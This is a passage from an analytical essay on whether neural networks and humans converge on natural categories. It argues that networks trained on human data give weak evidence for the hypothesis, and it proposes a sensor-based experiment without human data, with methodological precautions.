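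The answer works, but it leaves the hypothesis's supporters with less evidence. It exempts most animals from the hypothesis, so supporters can no longer cite those animals' brains as examples of convergence. The remaining learners are mostly people and machines they have built. Agreement also levelled off in Koepke and colleagues' study while the captions were still getting longer, which suggests that missing information explains only part of the difference between learners.

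### Agreement that human data could explain

The machines in these comparisons have mostly learned from people. Image networks learn from photographs that people took, of things they found worth photographing, in colours meant for human eyes. People also named the categories, wrote the captions and borrowed ideas from the brain in designing the networks. Bosch and colleagues conclude that such networks share a human-centred Umwelt. Huh and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the wish to imitate human reasoning could push AI systems towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

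Suppose networks trained on human data have a 95% chance of sharing our broad categories if the world-based view is right, and a 90% chance if the learner-relative view is right. Finding that they do share them multiplies the odds in favour of the world-based view by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. For a capable network trained without human data, the two chances might be 80% and 20%, and the same finding would multiply the odds by 4. These percentages are invented, but they show why many more comparisons with networks trained on human data would add little evidence.

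The effect of word frequency is similarly ambiguous. Bangachev and colleagues found that networks agree more about common words than rare ones. They attribute this to the amount of data, since a network represents a word less precisely when its training data contains few examples of it. This explanation is reasonable on any view of the hypothesis. But words are common because people often talk about the things they name, so the networks agree most about what matters most to people.

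Existing evidence supports the claim that people and many neural networks already use some of the same broad categories. It can't show that they share these categories because the categories are natural, nor can it show what other categories people could find or learn.

### A test without human data

The models of matter come closest to what is needed, because many of them learned from simulated atoms instead of photographs and captions. Their convergence is evidence that different networks can find the same structure in data that contains no human scenes or everyday categories. But people chose the simulations and the quantities to predict, and Edamadaka and colleagues didn't compare the models with people. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) also moves away from everyday scenes by applying the nearest-neighbour score to 16,384 objects from two telescope surveys. Several of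 its networks, such as DINOv2, belong to families that researchers first developed for ordinary photographs, so they don't remove the human influence either.

Bosch and colleagues propose comparisons across a much wider range of data, network designs, species and senses, including smell and echolocation. To find out about people in particular, researchers could send machines with sonar, radar and chemical sensors along random routes through streets, woods and harbours. They would train networks of several designs to predict the next readings, without photographs, labels or text. A camera on each machine would take pictures at the same moments, but only people would see them. These people would judge which scenes were most alike, and the researchers would compare their judgements with the networks' nearest neighbours.

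The earlier results suggest several precautions:

- Untrained networks should take the same test, so that researchers can subtract agreement that comes from the input and the design alone.
- The collection of scenes should be large, and the researchers should compare small groups of neighbours as well as broad categories.
- They should measure how well each network predicts, to rule out shared ignorance.
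- They should leave out distinctions that the sensors can't register, such as the colour of a wall, because a failure there would say nothing about naturalness.

They should also train some of the networks for different goals, such as avoiding collisions in one group and finding metal in another. If naturalness is a property of the world, capable networks in both groups should classify solid objects, water and animals much as people do. If it depends mainly on similarity between learners, the trained networks should agree with people little more than the untrained ones do, except where their goals match ours. The view based on shared pressures also predicts agreement about solid objects, so this test would do less to distinguish it from the world-based view. To tell those two apart, the researchers would have to change the pressures too, for instance by giving some networks so much memory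 that they had little need to compress.

Low agreement would not show that the hypothesis doesn't apply to people, since they might still be able to learn the networks' way of grouping things. The researchers could test this by finding a grouping that many of the networks share and people lack, then trying to teach it to people, as others have done with AlphaZero's chess concepts.
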